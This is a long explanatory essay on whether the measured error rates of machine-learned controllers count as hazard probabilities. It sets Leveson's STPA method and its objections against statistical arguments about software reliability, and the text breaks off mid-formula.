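# Error rates of machine-learned controllers and the systems-theoretic objection to hazard probabilities

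## Unsafe control actions and error rates

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out, before an accident happens, how a system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for systems in which software and people make many of the decisions. It produces a list of dangerous behaviours that the design must prevent or contain.

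In machine learning, engineers fit a program, usually called a model, to examples instead of writing out its rules. They describe what can go wrong with an error rate, the share of test cases on which the model's output is wrong. Both this description and STPA's apply when a model helps to control something that can hurt people, such as the brakes of a car. Leveson and the engineers who follow her hold that nobody can put a meaningful probability on the hazards that STPA finds in software, yet machine-learning engineers seem to measure such a probability every time they run a test.

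### The four steps of STPA

Traditional hazard analysis estimates how often each component of a system fails and combines the estimates into a figure for the whole. In their *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) object that many accidents involve no failed component. In one of their examples, a rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car moving with its engine off. The devices worked as intended when they disabled cars parked on moving ferries, but the ferry system then came to a halt until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson's model of accidents, on which STPA is based, therefore treats safety as a problem of keeping the whole system's behaviour within safe limits, and accidents as the result of inadequate control.

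An STPA analysis has four steps. Engineers begin by agreeing on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, injuries, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information, and then on the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. This definition separates what designers can control from what they cannot. The designers of a chemical plant can't control the wind, so a release of toxic material is a hazard even when the wind carries it away from the town. A broken part is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. Brake failure, for example, could cause the hazard of an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground.

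The next step is to model the system as a set of feedback loops, called the control structure. A human or automatic controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. To choose its actions, the controller needs a process model, which is information about the current state of what it controls, such as whether the aircraft has landed or the runway is clear. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson writes that an incorrect process model is the most common cause of accidents that result from unsafe controller actions. For example, a pilot who thinks the aircraft is flying normally when it has stalled will not make the manoeuvre that would save it.

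In the third step, the engineers examine every control action to find when it would be unsafe. An unsafe control action is one that, given or withheld, will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas hold that there are only four types. The controller may withhold an action that the situation requires, or provide one that the situation makes dangerous. It may provide a suitable action too early, too late or out of order. Or it may stop the action too soon or continue it too long.

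The engineers look for causes only in the last step, when they identify loss scenarios. A loss scenario describes what could cause an unsafe control action, or what could prevent the machinery from carrying out a sound command. The cause may be a dead power supply, a flawed algorithm, a bad instruction from another controller, or a process model that does not match the world. The engineers use their findings to change the design, perhaps by adding a requirement or a controller, and can then repeat the analysis on the changed system.

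Researchers have since applied the method to AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to study the danger that people lose control of AI systems. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) restates the steps for software engineers and data scientists. One of its examples of an unsafe control action is an output filter that suppresses a model's correct answers.

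### The same brake command on takeoff and on landing

The handbook's worked example is the braking system of an airliner. A computer, the Brake System Control Unit, has an autobrake function that applies the wheel brakes on landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff. Leveson and Thomas write that nobody can tell whether the unit's brake command could be unsafe without knowing the context.

An aircraft needs its brakes during the landing roll, so withholding them is dangerous. Braking during a normal takeoff takes away speed the aircraft needs to fly, and may do so after V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the takeoff.

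Leveson and Thomas write the takeoff case as a sentence with five parts. The autobrake (source) provides (type) the brake command (control action) during a normal takeoff (context), and a code at the end links the sentence to a hazard from the first step, here deceleration after V1. Negating the sentence gives the requirement that the autobrake must not provide the brake command during a normal takeoff.

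The sentence needs its fourth part, the context, to be useful. Leveson and Thomas remark that engineers would never include a command in the design if it were unsafe in every context. Leveson's column gives the example of firing a gun. Someone who fires a gun in a large deserted area, pointing it away from themselves, may do no harm, but someone who fires it the same way in a crowded mall very probably will.

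The context must also describe the true state of the world. An entry should read "The autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" rather than "The autobrake brakes when it wrongly detects a landing", because the mistaken detection is a cause and belongs in the fourth step. In the landing case, such a mistake can occur without any broken part. On a wet runway, the wheels may hydroplane and turn too slowly. The control unit, which relies partly on wheel speed to detect touchdown, then registers the aircraft as still airborne and withholds the brakes.

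An unsafe control action does not always lead to a hazard. If the autobrake comes on early in the takeoff run, the pilots may notice at once and switch it off. Leveson and Thomas decline to argue about how likely that is. They write that STPA is "a worst-case analysis method", and a safeguard elsewhere in the aircraft is no reason to remove an unsafe control action from the list.

### How engineers measure an error rate

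Written requirements of this kind suit an autobrake. They are much harder to produce for a program that recognises pedestrians in camera images, because nobody knows how to state in rules what a pedestrian looks like from every angle and in every light. Engineers instead collect a training set of examples that people have labelled with the correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs on those examples are close to the labels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the data specify what the component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete because no data set covers every combination of inputs.

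A good score on the training set is little evidence of how well a predictor will do on new cases. In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give the example of predicting from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. One predictor memorises every papaya in the training set and declares all others bad. It makes no mistakes on the training set, but it is wrong about half of the new papayas, because half of all papayas in the example are tasty.

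What matters, then, is how the model does on cases it has not met, and for that somebody has to say where the cases come from. Let *D* be a probability distribution over inputs *x* and their correct answers *y*, and let *f* be the model. The error rate of *f* on *D* is

err<sub>D</sub>(*f*) = P[*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*], for (*x*, *y*) drawn at random from *D*.

The error rate is the probability that *f*(*x*) is wrong for a random draw of *x* from *D*. MIT's *Classification Fundamentals*, a set of graduate course notes, gives the standard assumption that *D* is unknown but fixed. Since *D* is unknown, engineers cannot calculate the error rate, so they estimate it by counting the wrong outputs on a sample of fresh examples and dividing by the sample size.

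The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the examples are fresh. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, warns against reusing them. An engineer who tries many models on one test set and keeps the best will get an error estimate that is too low, sometimes substantially. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, picks its winners using a separate secret test set for which nobody has seen a score.

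Textbooks also call this quantity the "risk" of a model, which can be confused with safety risk. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines it as an average error over random draws and adds in a footnote that it "has no relation with the safety risk".

An error rate depends on both the model and the distribution, which is why it carries the subscript *D*. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network in simulation to fly a small delivery drone, then tested how well the same network flew past an obstacle in different winds. It succeeded on every flight in still air, on 95% at a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second, on 55% at 9 and on 40% at 18. Each figure comes from about 20 simulated flights, so the exact percentages are rough, but a fall from 20 successes to 11 is too large to put down to luck.

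The correct failure rate for this network depends on *D*. A test split evenly between still air and wind at 9 metres per second would give 22.5%, while one with nine flights in ten in still air and the rest in that wind would give 4.5%.

The same ambiguity occurs in tests of language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. It notes that evaluators often report one number without saying clearly which they mean.

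An error rate also depends on what the testers count as an error. Senczyszyn and colleagues required the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and they listed coming closer as a hazard in their STPA. In still air, the drone had a perfect success rate at getting past a single tree over 20 flights, but it still violated the minimum separation.

### A vehicle that must brake for pedestrians

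Consider a hypothetical self-driving vehicle on city streets, which can be described in terms of both unsafe control actions and error rates. A model trained on labelled street scenes uses the vehicle's camera images to detect whether a pedestrian is in its path, and the vehicle brakes or drives on accordingly. The vehicle therefore has a learned controller, meaning one whose decisions, or whose picture of the world, come from a model trained on data. Leveson's column mentions the danger such a vehicle poses, which is that a driver, human or computerised, does not see the pedestrian and does not brake in time.

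The loss to prevent is death or injury. The hazard is that the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian. Its main unsafe control action has the same five parts as the autobrake's:

| Part | Airliner autobrake | City vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Autobrake | Learned controller |
| Type | Provides | Does not provide |
| Control action | Brake command | Brake command |
| Context | During a normal takeoff | While the vehicle approaches a pedestrian in its path |
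| Link to hazard | Deceleration after V1 | Vehicle does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian |

Braking can also be the dangerous choice for the vehicle, e.g., when it stops hard on a clear road with traffic close behind, though failing to brake is more dangerous for a person in the road. Senczyszyn and colleagues list both kinds of error for their drone, which may fail to avoid an obstacle or swerve to avoid one that is not there. The automatic emergency braking rule from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, also has separate test procedures for pedestrian braking and false activation.

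The model's mistakes enter the analysis in its fourth step. Suppose somebody is crossing the street and the model outputs "no pedestrian". The controller's process model then does not match the street, as with the autobrake on the wet runway, and the controller does not brake. An STPA analyst records this as a scenario the design has to deal with, whether it would happen every week or once in the life of the fleet, while a machine-learning engineer counts it as one wrong output in a sample from *D*.

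Neither side expects the count to reach zero. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, advises engineers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component that will eventually make mistakes, and the National Academies expect that machine-learned perception systems will never be perfect. The two sides disagree about what the count means. Leveson and Thomas hold that failures can be given a likelihood only if they are stochastic, i.e., follow a probability distribution, and that software does not meet this condition. The vehicle's learned controller is software, yet its errors over random draws from *D* have a probability by definition, and engineers can estimate it. Does a measured error rate, then, supply the probability that systems-theoretic engineers say nobody can give?

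## The case against assigning probabilities

Leveson and Thomas want engineers to design out or control the hazards that STPA finds rather than assign them probabilities. Their case against probabilities has four premises, which concern randomness, the origin of software accidents, change over a system's life, and how engineers use probabilities. The premises are independent, so someone who thinks that software errors can have a probability may still doubt that last year's figure will hold next year, or worry that a low figure will tempt a design team to stop work on a hazard.

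### Wear-out and design errors

Traditional hazard analysis bases its probabilities on how often parts fail. Engineers can't predict when a particular valve will stick, but if a steady share of identical valves sticks each year, they can use that share in their calculations. Leveson and Thomas accept this reasoning for the electromechanical systems of the past. But it depends on the assumption that failures are stochastic, and they write that "software and humans do not satisfy this assumption".

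In a footnote, they call something stochastic if it "can be described by a probability distribution or pattern" and analysed statistically to find its average behaviour or expected range, but not predicted precisely. This broad definition requires only that some distribution describe the failures, not that they come from wear or any other physical process.

*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) criticizes the risk matrix, a table in which engineers rate each danger by its severity and likelihood. Leveson sets software apart because it is "pure design" and does not wear out. A mistake in a program produces the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances recur, which engineers call a systematic failure.

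Duplicating a component protects against independent failures, but not against a design fault that both copies share. If two pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail that day is 1 in a million. Two computers that run the same faulty program on the same data will fail together, so the second adds no protection against the fault. Leveson makes the same point about hardware, where a spare part with the same design error is no better than the original.

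A trained model usually behaves like any other program in this respect. If one copy of the city vehicle's pedestrian detector misses a pedestrian in an image, a second copy will miss the same pedestrian in that image. If the premise means only that software failures are systematic, it is true of learned controllers, but it is no objection to probabilities under the footnote's definition. The circumstances that trigger a systematic failure may still arise at random, and statisticians defend the error rate on that basis. To rule probabilities out, Leveson and Thomas need the stronger claim that no distribution describes the failures. Engineers can test that claim by drawing several large, fresh samples from the same source and comparing the share of wrong outputs in each. If the claim is right, the shares should not agree.

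### Accidents in which nothing failed

Software can also contribute to an accident when every component works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected with sensors on the landing legs. These sensors were expected to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The developers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Accurate failure probabilities for the sensors and the processor would not have covered this accident.

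Leveson holds that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, often omissions, rather than coding errors. In one of her examples, she compares engineers' STPA of an upgraded Black Hawk, a US Army helicopter, with the official risk assessment. The assessors had rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, and had considered only duplicate hardware and rigorous software development as protections. Neither helps with a flawed requirement, which a rigorous team will implement as written.

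Unlike the STPA, the official assessment also left out the conditions behind a 1994 accident, in which American F-15 pilots shot down Black Hawks after the helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers in a radar aircraft lost communication with one another. Leveson adds that assessors usually rate failures one at a time. A crew may cope without an altitude reading or without a heading, so each loss gets a low rating. Losing both in poor visibility could well cause a crash, but the assessors have not rated the combination.

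Such cases are not enough to judge the assessments, which would require following all the systems that received them. In slides for a 2024 talk, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson writes that every accident she has seen had a probabilistic risk assessment showing that it could not happen. But someone who studies accidents would see many low estimates even if the estimates were good. If an accident has a true chance of one in a million per flight, a fleet that makes several million flights will probably have one, and accident investigators don't write reports on the systems that never crashed.

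Leveson gives better evidence in the same slides, citing two scientific evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment, from the 1980s and 2002, in which the results varied by three to four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Numbers that vary so much are a poor basis for a decision. However, these estimates were for whole systems and depended on many judgements by the analysts. Two laboratories that count one model's wrong outputs on the same test set should get the same number. The evaluations therefore cast doubt on calculations that start with an error rate and add a series of guesses, but not on the error rate itself.

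### Training data as a specification

The premise about requirements applies less obviously to a component that learns from examples. However, the National Academies view the training data as the component's specification. On this view, a flaw in the data resembles a flaw in the requirements.

The lander's missing requirement corresponds to a gap in the data. If a collection of street scenes contains no wheelchair users at night, nothing in the specification covers them. Data can also contain the equivalent of a wrong requirement. People prepare images for training by drawing a box around each object and naming it. If they forget the box around a pedestrian, they train the model to treat that pedestrian as background. Sometimes the examples specify something nobody intended. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of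 a bear.

A larger training dataset reduces these problems but cannot remove them. The National Academies explain that safety on inputs missing from the data depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means roughly that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting this assumption.

A gap of this kind may have no effect on the measured error rate. Engineers often divide one collection of examples into a training set and a test set. If the collection has no examples of wheelchair users at night, neither set has any, and the vehicle's model could still score perfectly. The score would be accurate for the distribution the examples came from, just as the lander's software could have passed every test of its written requirements. The National Academies recommend that a separate team write its own data requirements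 for testing. This would reveal a gap that only one team had overlooked, but not one that both had overlooked.

The comparison with requirements is imperfect because a learned controller can violate its specification, whereas the software in Leveson's typical accident did what its specification demanded. A learned controller may miss a pedestrian in daylight even though its training set contains thousands of similar examples. The National Academies find that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors give an incomplete picture and partly because learning is statistical. Training also tends to favour common cases over rare ones. An error rate counts these mistakes, and Leveson's argument about requirements is no reason to distrust the count. If she is right, engineers should expect learned controllers to cause some accidents through errors that tests measured and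 others in situations missing from both the tests and the training data.

Engineers can treat data as a specification and still assign probabilities to hazards. The National Academies describe a conventional safety process in which engineers evaluate the likelihood and consequences of each hazard, and they want engineers to measure the error rates of learned components.

### Past frequencies and later changes

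An accurate count can also go out of date. Leveson writes that "the past is a poor predictor of the future", and gives two reasons. Organisations usually build a new system because the existing ones are no longer good enough, so it differs from the systems that supplied the historical data. Even when a design stays the same, people almost always come to use it differently or in different surroundings.

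Leveson and Thomas give an example in which the manufacturer had determined that an aircraft battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Batteries are physical parts that can wear out, so software's lack of randomness does not explain the error, and probability estimates can also be wrong for hardware.

Their longest example is a catalyst used in chemical plants. In the 1970s, engineers determined it was inert and judged that it had no chance of contributing to an accident. Its composition and manufacture changed over the following years, and two explosions related to it occurred at one company's plants. When the company designed another plant, its engineers still assumed the catalyst was inert and ignored it in their risk assessment. That plant later had a serious accident involving the catalyst.

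The catalyst case is good evidence that a safety assumption can stop being true, but weaker evidence against estimating probabilities from accident counts. The designers mistakenly kept an old judgement that the risk was zero after two explosions had contradicted it. An engineer who had kept a record of accidents per plant would have done better. Leveson and Thomas conclude that the first explosion should have triggered a review, and they advise engineers to write down the assumptions behind a design and check them during operation.

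Some of these assumptions are numerical. The designers of TCAS, a system that warns airline pilots of possible collisions, provided for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They assumed that traffic might become that dense by 1990 and would not get denser for the next 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depended on this figure.

For learned controllers, the premise implies that an error rate measured before release may stop being accurate even if nobody alters the model. The delivery drone's results suggest this, since its failure rate rose with the wind. Leveson makes the stronger claim that it is "essentially impossible" to estimate future changes and their effects. The drone's testers could measure the effect of wind in advance because they had thought of it, so her claim is more plausible for changes that nobody has thought to test.

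### Hazards that engineers dismiss as unlikely

The remaining premise would matter even if engineers knew every probability exactly. Leveson and Thomas write that in a very common kind of accident, engineers had identified the technical causes during development but dismissed them as too unlikely to need attention. They recommend against using any probability, calculated or informal, to justify ignoring a hazard, though they admit this may not be politically possible.

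Leveson's two military cases support the warning. In the Black Hawk study, STPA produced realistic scenarios for every specific failure dismissed as improbable in the official assessment. She also describes a naval vessel whose operators relied on the official assessment of its positioning system and ignored an STPA. The vessel collided with a nuclear submarine within two months of entering service. Leveson writes that the cause "sounds like" a scenario from the STPA, which suggests a match but does not document one.

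Wanting a probability can also distort the analysis before anyone calculates one. The safety analysis of TCAS, which Leveson worked on, used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an accident. The analysts aimed for completeness and included events they could not assign a probability to. Leveson calls the tree the most complete she has seen in 35 years, and says that analysts who want a final probability leave such events out.

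She argues that psychological biases add to the problem. Drawing on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, she writes that people judge an event unlikely when they can't easily think of a way for it to happen, and often stop looking for causes once they have found one. Reviewers may then fail to correct the mistake, because people tend to challenge a number less than they would a written argument.

According to this premise, a team that measures a very low error rate for its pedestrian detector will be more inclined to leave out a second sensor or a lower speed limit, whether or not the measurement is correct. Because this is a prediction about engineers, no test of the detector can refute it. Checking the prediction would require comparing the designs of teams that work with probabilities with those of teams that do not. Leveson's cases are a start, but she chose them to illustrate her argument.

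Ruling out likelihood also creates a practical difficulty. No team can give unlimited attention to every scenario, so it needs another way to decide which to work on first. Severity helps when one scenario would kill people and another would only delay them, but it is of little use for the city vehicle, where most of the unsafe control actions could end in a death.

### Strength of controls in place of likelihood

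Leveson makes two concessions in her 2019 paper that bear on this difficulty. The first is that for critical hardware failures, engineers can compute mathematically how much redundancy reduces the likelihood, although such failures are only some of the causes that STPA can find. She also keeps the likelihood column of the risk matrix and proposes to fill it in differently. Engineers would rate a hazard by the strength of the controls available against its causes, with a four-level ranking as one possible scheme. For the city vehicle, where the cause is a missed pedestrian, it might look like this:

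| Rank | Strength of the control | Possible control for the city vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | The design eliminates the cause | Barriers keep pedestrians off the vehicle's route |
| 2 | The design reduces or controls the cause | A heat-sensing camera helps to detect people at night |
| 3 | The system or its operators detect the cause and limit its effects | A separate radar unit brakes for any object ahead |
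| 4 | Only training and procedures are available | A safety driver has instructions to watch the road |

Leveson has used such scores on real projects. For a NASA study of crewed space missions, experts rated the effectiveness of possible safety measures from 1 to 4, and a computer combined these with other ratings into a risk score for each of hundreds of candidate designs. She therefore objects to probabilities without a sound basis, not to numbers as such.

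Leveson acknowledges that the scheme assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely. The assumption is sensible, but it means engineers still estimate likelihood, indirectly and as a rank. It is also unclear whether the ranks predict accidents better than the old ratings did. Leveson says she knows of no scientific evaluation of the risk matrix's accuracy, and she offers none for her replacement.

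Error rates can still be used in this scheme. Leveson suggests that, within each rank, engineers might grade controls by how thoroughly they deal with a cause. If one heat-sensing camera cuts missed pedestrians by half and another by a tenth, their measured error rates are an obvious basis for the grade. Each rate would then be evidence about one control, and engineers would not have to treat it as the probability of the hazard.

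### Expecting the model to fail

Leveson and Thomas developed these arguments for software in general, and their recent remarks on machine learning are brief. In her 2024 slides, Leveson says that probabilistic risk assessment does not work for software, new technology or new designs. She mentions machine learning only in a list of new research, as one of the "new types of technology" to which researchers might extend STPA. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) tested ChatGPT as an assistant to the safety analyst. He gave it the handbook, asked it to analyse a generic satellite, and had it correct its results where necessary. His test is relevant to who might perform an STPA, but does not address whether a learned controller's errors have a probability.

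In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology explicitly extends the objection to machine-learned controllers. Dobbe points out that training makes desirable outputs more probable, so it can reduce the chance of an unsafe output but cannot guarantee that none will occur. The training objective also combines many dangerous situations into a single quantity, without listing them or stating what should protect people in each. Following an earlier paper with Deborah Raji, Dobbe concludes that engineers should expect the model to fail and examine the safeguards that take over when it does.

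Dobbe applies this to a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla was driving on Autopilot when a lorry crossed the highway in front of it. The car did not brake, and its driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automation "was not designed to, and could not," identify the crossing lorry. It also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. An error rate for the objects the system was designed to detect would have left out this lorry, much as the lander's requirements left out the false signals from its legs.

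In Dobbe's view, the makers could remedy the problem by ensuring that the vision system detects predictable situations such as a crossing lorry, or by restricting its use to situations in which its errors cannot create a hazard. Neither remedy depends on showing that errors lack a probability, and Dobbe assumes, when describing training, that unsafe outputs have one. The argument is closer to Leveson's premise about purpose, since reducing the chance of failure does not replace deciding what should happen when the model fails. Dobbe also says that AI systems, together with the people and organisations around them, are not "regular and random enough" for a purely statistical study, but this claim is about the whole system and leaves open whether a model's error rate is meaningful.

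Restricting a system's use can be hard because enforcing the restriction may require another trained model. Engineers call the conditions under which a system is meant to operate its operational design domain. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. To stay within those limits, the car must detect its location and the weather. It can get its position from satellites, but it may need a camera and a trained model to detect fog, and that model will also make errors. An engineer who follows Dobbe's advice still has to ask how often the safeguard will fail, and if the safeguard uses a trained model, part of the answer will be that model's error rate.

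## The case that measured error rates are real probabilities

The dispute over whether a program's failures can have a probability is much older than machine learning. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall that thirty years earlier some software experts called program reliability a meaningless idea because programs fail systematically. Leveson and Thomas similarly write that software failures are not stochastic. Statisticians who study software have a reply that applies to learned controllers with little change.

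### Certain failures with uncertain triggers

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the usual contrast between random and systematic failures "very misleading". A systematic fault always causes a failure when its trigger occurs, but users care about when the failure will happen, and nobody knows that in advance. Littlewood concludes that engineers need probabilities for design faults just as they do for worn parts.

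Let *F* be the set of inputs on which a program gives a wrong output. The program contains no randomness, so *F* is fixed. If inputs follow an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the situations that arise in use, then the probability of failure on the next input is the probability that this input lies in *F*. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses everyone who carries a large umbrella and makes no other mistakes. If one pedestrian in 500 carries a large umbrella, the detector misses a randomly chosen pedestrian with probability 0.002.

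Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, make the same argument with a die. (Their Thomas is Martyn Thomas, not the John Thomas of the STPA handbook.) A robot hand tosses the die in a closed, draught-free room. The laws of motion determine which face lands uppermost, so an onlooker who filmed the release could calculate the result. For onlookers who know only that the speed, height and spin lie within wide ranges, each face has a probability of one in six. If the ranges are narrow enough, one face may become almost certain. The probability therefore depends on the range of tosses as well as on the die, much as the delivery drone's failure rate depended on the wind.

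Data on real programs suggest that design faults have rates. Littlewood reproduces estimates from a 1984 study of problem reports on nine IBM products. In every product, about a third of the faults were so hard to trigger that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running. About 1% of the faults or fewer would each appear about every 19 months. The proportions were similar across the nine products, which would be surprising if no distribution described software failures.

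### A software probability in a reactor's safety case

British nuclear engineers used a probability of this kind in the early 1990s, when the Sizewell B reactor needed a licence. According to Bishop and colleagues, the reactor's software-based protection system was at first required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be good enough for the software, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for the hardware.

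The regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative evidence, such as the quality of the production process. Extensive testing on representative demands supported it with high confidence only after licensing. The figure helped the engineers decide how much to require of the second system, but at the time of the decision it was a judgement rather than a measurement. Ladkin's chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* credits the statistical approach with success in assessing protection software at British nuclear plants.

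Bishop and colleagues separate uncertainty about the world, such as whether the next demand will be one that the software mishandles, from uncertainty about the assessment, since nobody knows the true failure probability exactly. They show that ignoring the second kind can be a serious mistake. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and has no opinion about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, that 1% is the chance that the system fails on every demand. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099, about eleven times the assessor's bound of 0.001.

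### The objection that conditions never repeat

Some safety engineers still reject the statistical approach. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), published in the journal of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, points out that safety standards conflict on the use of statistics. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, gives no guidance on reliability models because the available ones did not produce trustworthy results.

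They challenge the assumption that running a program is a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each succeed or fail, with the same chance of success every time. In one of their examples, a program's counter returns to zero after reaching 65,535, which makes the output wrong. A tester could watch 65,535 correct runs and feel very confident, but the next run would fail. In another example, a program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

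Littlewood and Strigini replied in a letter to the journal, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, and Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*. Ladkin argues that the examples do not meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process. This seems logically right. The leap-year tester used a run of consecutive days that happened to leave out 29 February. Days drawn at random from the whole four-year cycle would include that date once in 1,461 draws on average, and a failure rate estimated from them would be correct on average.

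The reply does not remove the practical difficulty, because a tester who has never heard of the leap-year fault has no reason to think that the date matters and so may not notice that the sample is unrepresentative. Littlewood concedes that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that at the time he wrote, nobody could test a program in one environment and use the statistical models to predict its reliability in another. Both sides therefore agree that a failure rate can be meaningless outside the conditions in which it was measured.

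Daniels and Tudor also concede that a constant chance of success may be a fair assumption for a simple safety interlock with no memory. A pedestrian detector that treats each camera image separately has no memory either, so the example of the counter does not apply to it. However, if each image counts as a trial, the trials are not independent. A camera takes many images a second, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next, nearly identical image. Engineers can avoid this by counting a whole approach to a pedestrian as one trial. This also helps when the vehicle's software remembers what it saw a moment ago, provided the memory does not carry over to the next pedestrian.

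### Chance in the input, in training and in the output

With learned components, chance can enter in three places. The most obvious is the input, where the argument for ordinary software applies directly. A trained detector is wrong on a fixed set of images, and its error rate is the probability that the next image belongs to that set.

Training also introduces randomness. Developers usually start a neural network from random settings and show it the examples in random order, and the examples are a sample. Two runs of the same procedure therefore produce models that make somewhat different mistakes. The model's error rate is a random quantity until training ends, after which the model is fixed and the manufacturer copies it into every vehicle.

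A thousand vehicles with the same model all depend on one training run, whereas a thousand valves from one factory are made separately, so their defects partly average out. If the training run produced a worse model than expected, every vehicle in the fleet is worse than expected. An engineer estimating the fleet's error rate should therefore test the model it uses and not rely on the average over training runs. That average is more useful to a company that retrains its model every month, because each update comes from a new run.

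A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program around it usually picks one at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer another. The pick comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that always gives the same output from the same starting point. Ladkin and colleagues use these generators as an example of deterministic software whose output nobody can predict in practice.

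If *e*(*x*) is the probability of a wrong output on input *x*, the error rate is the average of *e*(*x*) over the inputs. For a deterministic detector, *e*(*x*) is always 0 or 1. For a language model, it can be anything in between, and engineers can estimate it by running the model on the same input many times.

The distinction matters for design because two models can have the same error rate for different reasons. Imagine two language models that each have an error rate of 10%. The first has a 10% chance of error on every question, while the second always errs on one question in ten and never on the rest. Suppose each model samples three answers independently to every yes-or-no question and gives the majority answer. The first model is then wrong only when at least two of its answers are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The second is still wrong 10% of the time,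 because its three answers always agree. Leveson's warning that duplication does not protect against design errors is therefore true of the second model but not of the first.

### The handbook's definition of "stochastic"

The handbook's broad definition requires only that a probability distribution describe something nobody can predict precisely. Sampled outputs clearly meet it, and so do the results of training that hasn't happened yet. After training, the error rate is fixed but unknown, like the number of orange sweets in a jar, which Ladkin and colleagues use as an example of a settled fact that people can still bet on sensibly.

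Errors caused by the arrival of inputs meet the definition whenever the inputs come from a distribution. In a laboratory test they do, because the tester draws the examples at random. The handbook's statement about software is therefore too strong. The defensible version is that nobody knows which distribution of inputs a system will meet over its working life, or whether a single distribution will describe them. That claim is about what engineers can know of the world rather than about the nature of software.

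### Learned components and ordinary programs

If the argument works for a pedestrian detector, it should also work for an autobrake, since both can be wrong on a fixed set of inputs. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) nevertheless treats the two differently. It says that engineers have no practical way to determine failure probabilities for new software, but might be able to for learned classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

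The difference appears to be in how easily errors can be measured. If a detector errs on one image in a hundred, its error rate can be measured with a few thousand test images, whereas well-made aircraft software may run for years without a fault. Developers of learned components also have large collections of examples with correct answers, because they need them for training.

These answers also let testers judge a detector against what was actually in the street, whereas they usually judge an ordinary program against its written requirements. Daniels and Tudor know of no airliner destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. They do know of accidents in which the software met requirements that were unsafe. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, one factor was a rule that delayed the thrust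 reversers until both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight.

Counting departures from the requirements would have found no errors in that software. The problem could have shown up in a count of the landings on which the software wrongly treated the aircraft as airborne, if the testers had included landings like the one at Warsaw. Engineers can test ordinary software in this way too. Learned components therefore make the error rate easier to see, but apart from sampled outputs they do not introduce a new kind of failure.

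### Bounds on the error of a trained model

Safety engineers need a figure that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. Kaindl and Kramer propose deriving it from a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how much worse a model can be on new cases than on its training examples. They would then use this figure to calculate the probability of each hazard and compare the result with a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate that a safety standard or regulator accepts.

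The simplest such bound applies when the training algorithm chooses from *N* possible models using *n* examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of those models satisfies

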